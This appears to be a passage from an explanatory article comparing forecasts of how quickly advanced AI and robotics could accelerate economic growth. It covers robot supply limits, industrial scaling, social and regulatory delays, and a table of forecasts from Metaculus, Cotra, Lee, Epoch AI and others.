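The robotics lag accounts for much of the disagreement. Denain and Rivière found that current supplies of parts would limit the world to about 500,000 humanoids a year, which makes Cotra's year or two look very short. Cotra's estimate would be more plausible if robot factories had already expanded greatly before AI overtook human experts, and Cotra does expect weaker AI to have changed the world considerably by then. Lee's estimate, on the other hand, relies on the experience of companies that had only human engineers.

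The speed of industry seems to matter less, at least among people who have calculated it. Forethought estimates that the number of robots could double in about a year, and Binder's figures for an automated economy are similar. His fastest and slowest cases for the first doubling of energy differ by only about four years. But both cases come from the same model, so that range can't account for the possibility that the model might leave out an important bottleneck.

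People used to the pace of AI may also expect factories to improve too quickly. Forethought reports that AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, and guesses that robot technology takes one to four years to do the same.

Social limits produce the longest delays. Cotra doubts that regulation, company culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because AI companies are eager to automate and could take over suppliers that moved too slowly. That seems plausible for chip designers and data centres, but less so for copper mines and electricity grids, which need government permits and the consent of people who live nearby. The economists' comparison with electricity may overstate the delay, because factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, whereas AI could plan much of its own introduction.

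Cotra thinks the two sides also draw on different periods of history, with sceptics looking at the steady growth of the past 100 to 150 years and people who expect explosive growth looking at the acceleration over the past 10,000. Each side also has an explanation for why the other is wrong. Sceptics have seen many predictions of a productivity boom fail, while people who expect explosive growth think sceptics keep naming bottlenecks that would bring growth down from 1,000% a year, but not as far as 2%.

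Beliefs about the speed of change also affect how people want governments to respond. Cotra notes that some people who want to speed AI up expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread, and would like to cut that to 35. Some who want to slow it down fear that AI could transform society in a year or less, and would like it to take ten years. If governments came to share that fear, they might impose delays that would make the forecasts of rapid change wrong.

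The table below puts the main forecasts side by side.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Starting point | End point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Early 2025 | AGI | World GDP 25% above every earlier year | Median of 4 years |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | AGI | Five years later | Average growth of 7.6% a year |
| Cotra | January 2026 | Date of forecast | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within 10 years |
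| Lee | 2026 | Date of forecast | Self-sufficient AI | Median of 50 years |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | Date of forecast | 2035 | Growth of about 10% a year |
| Besiroglu | Spring 2023 | AI that can do most or all human tasks | Ten times past growth for a decade | 65% chance |
| Clancy | Spring 2023 | AI that can do most or all human tasks | Ten times past growth for a decade | 10–20% chance |
| Economists in the survey | October 2025 to February 2026 | Rapid progress in AI and robotics by 2030 | 2045–49 | US growth of 3.5% a year |
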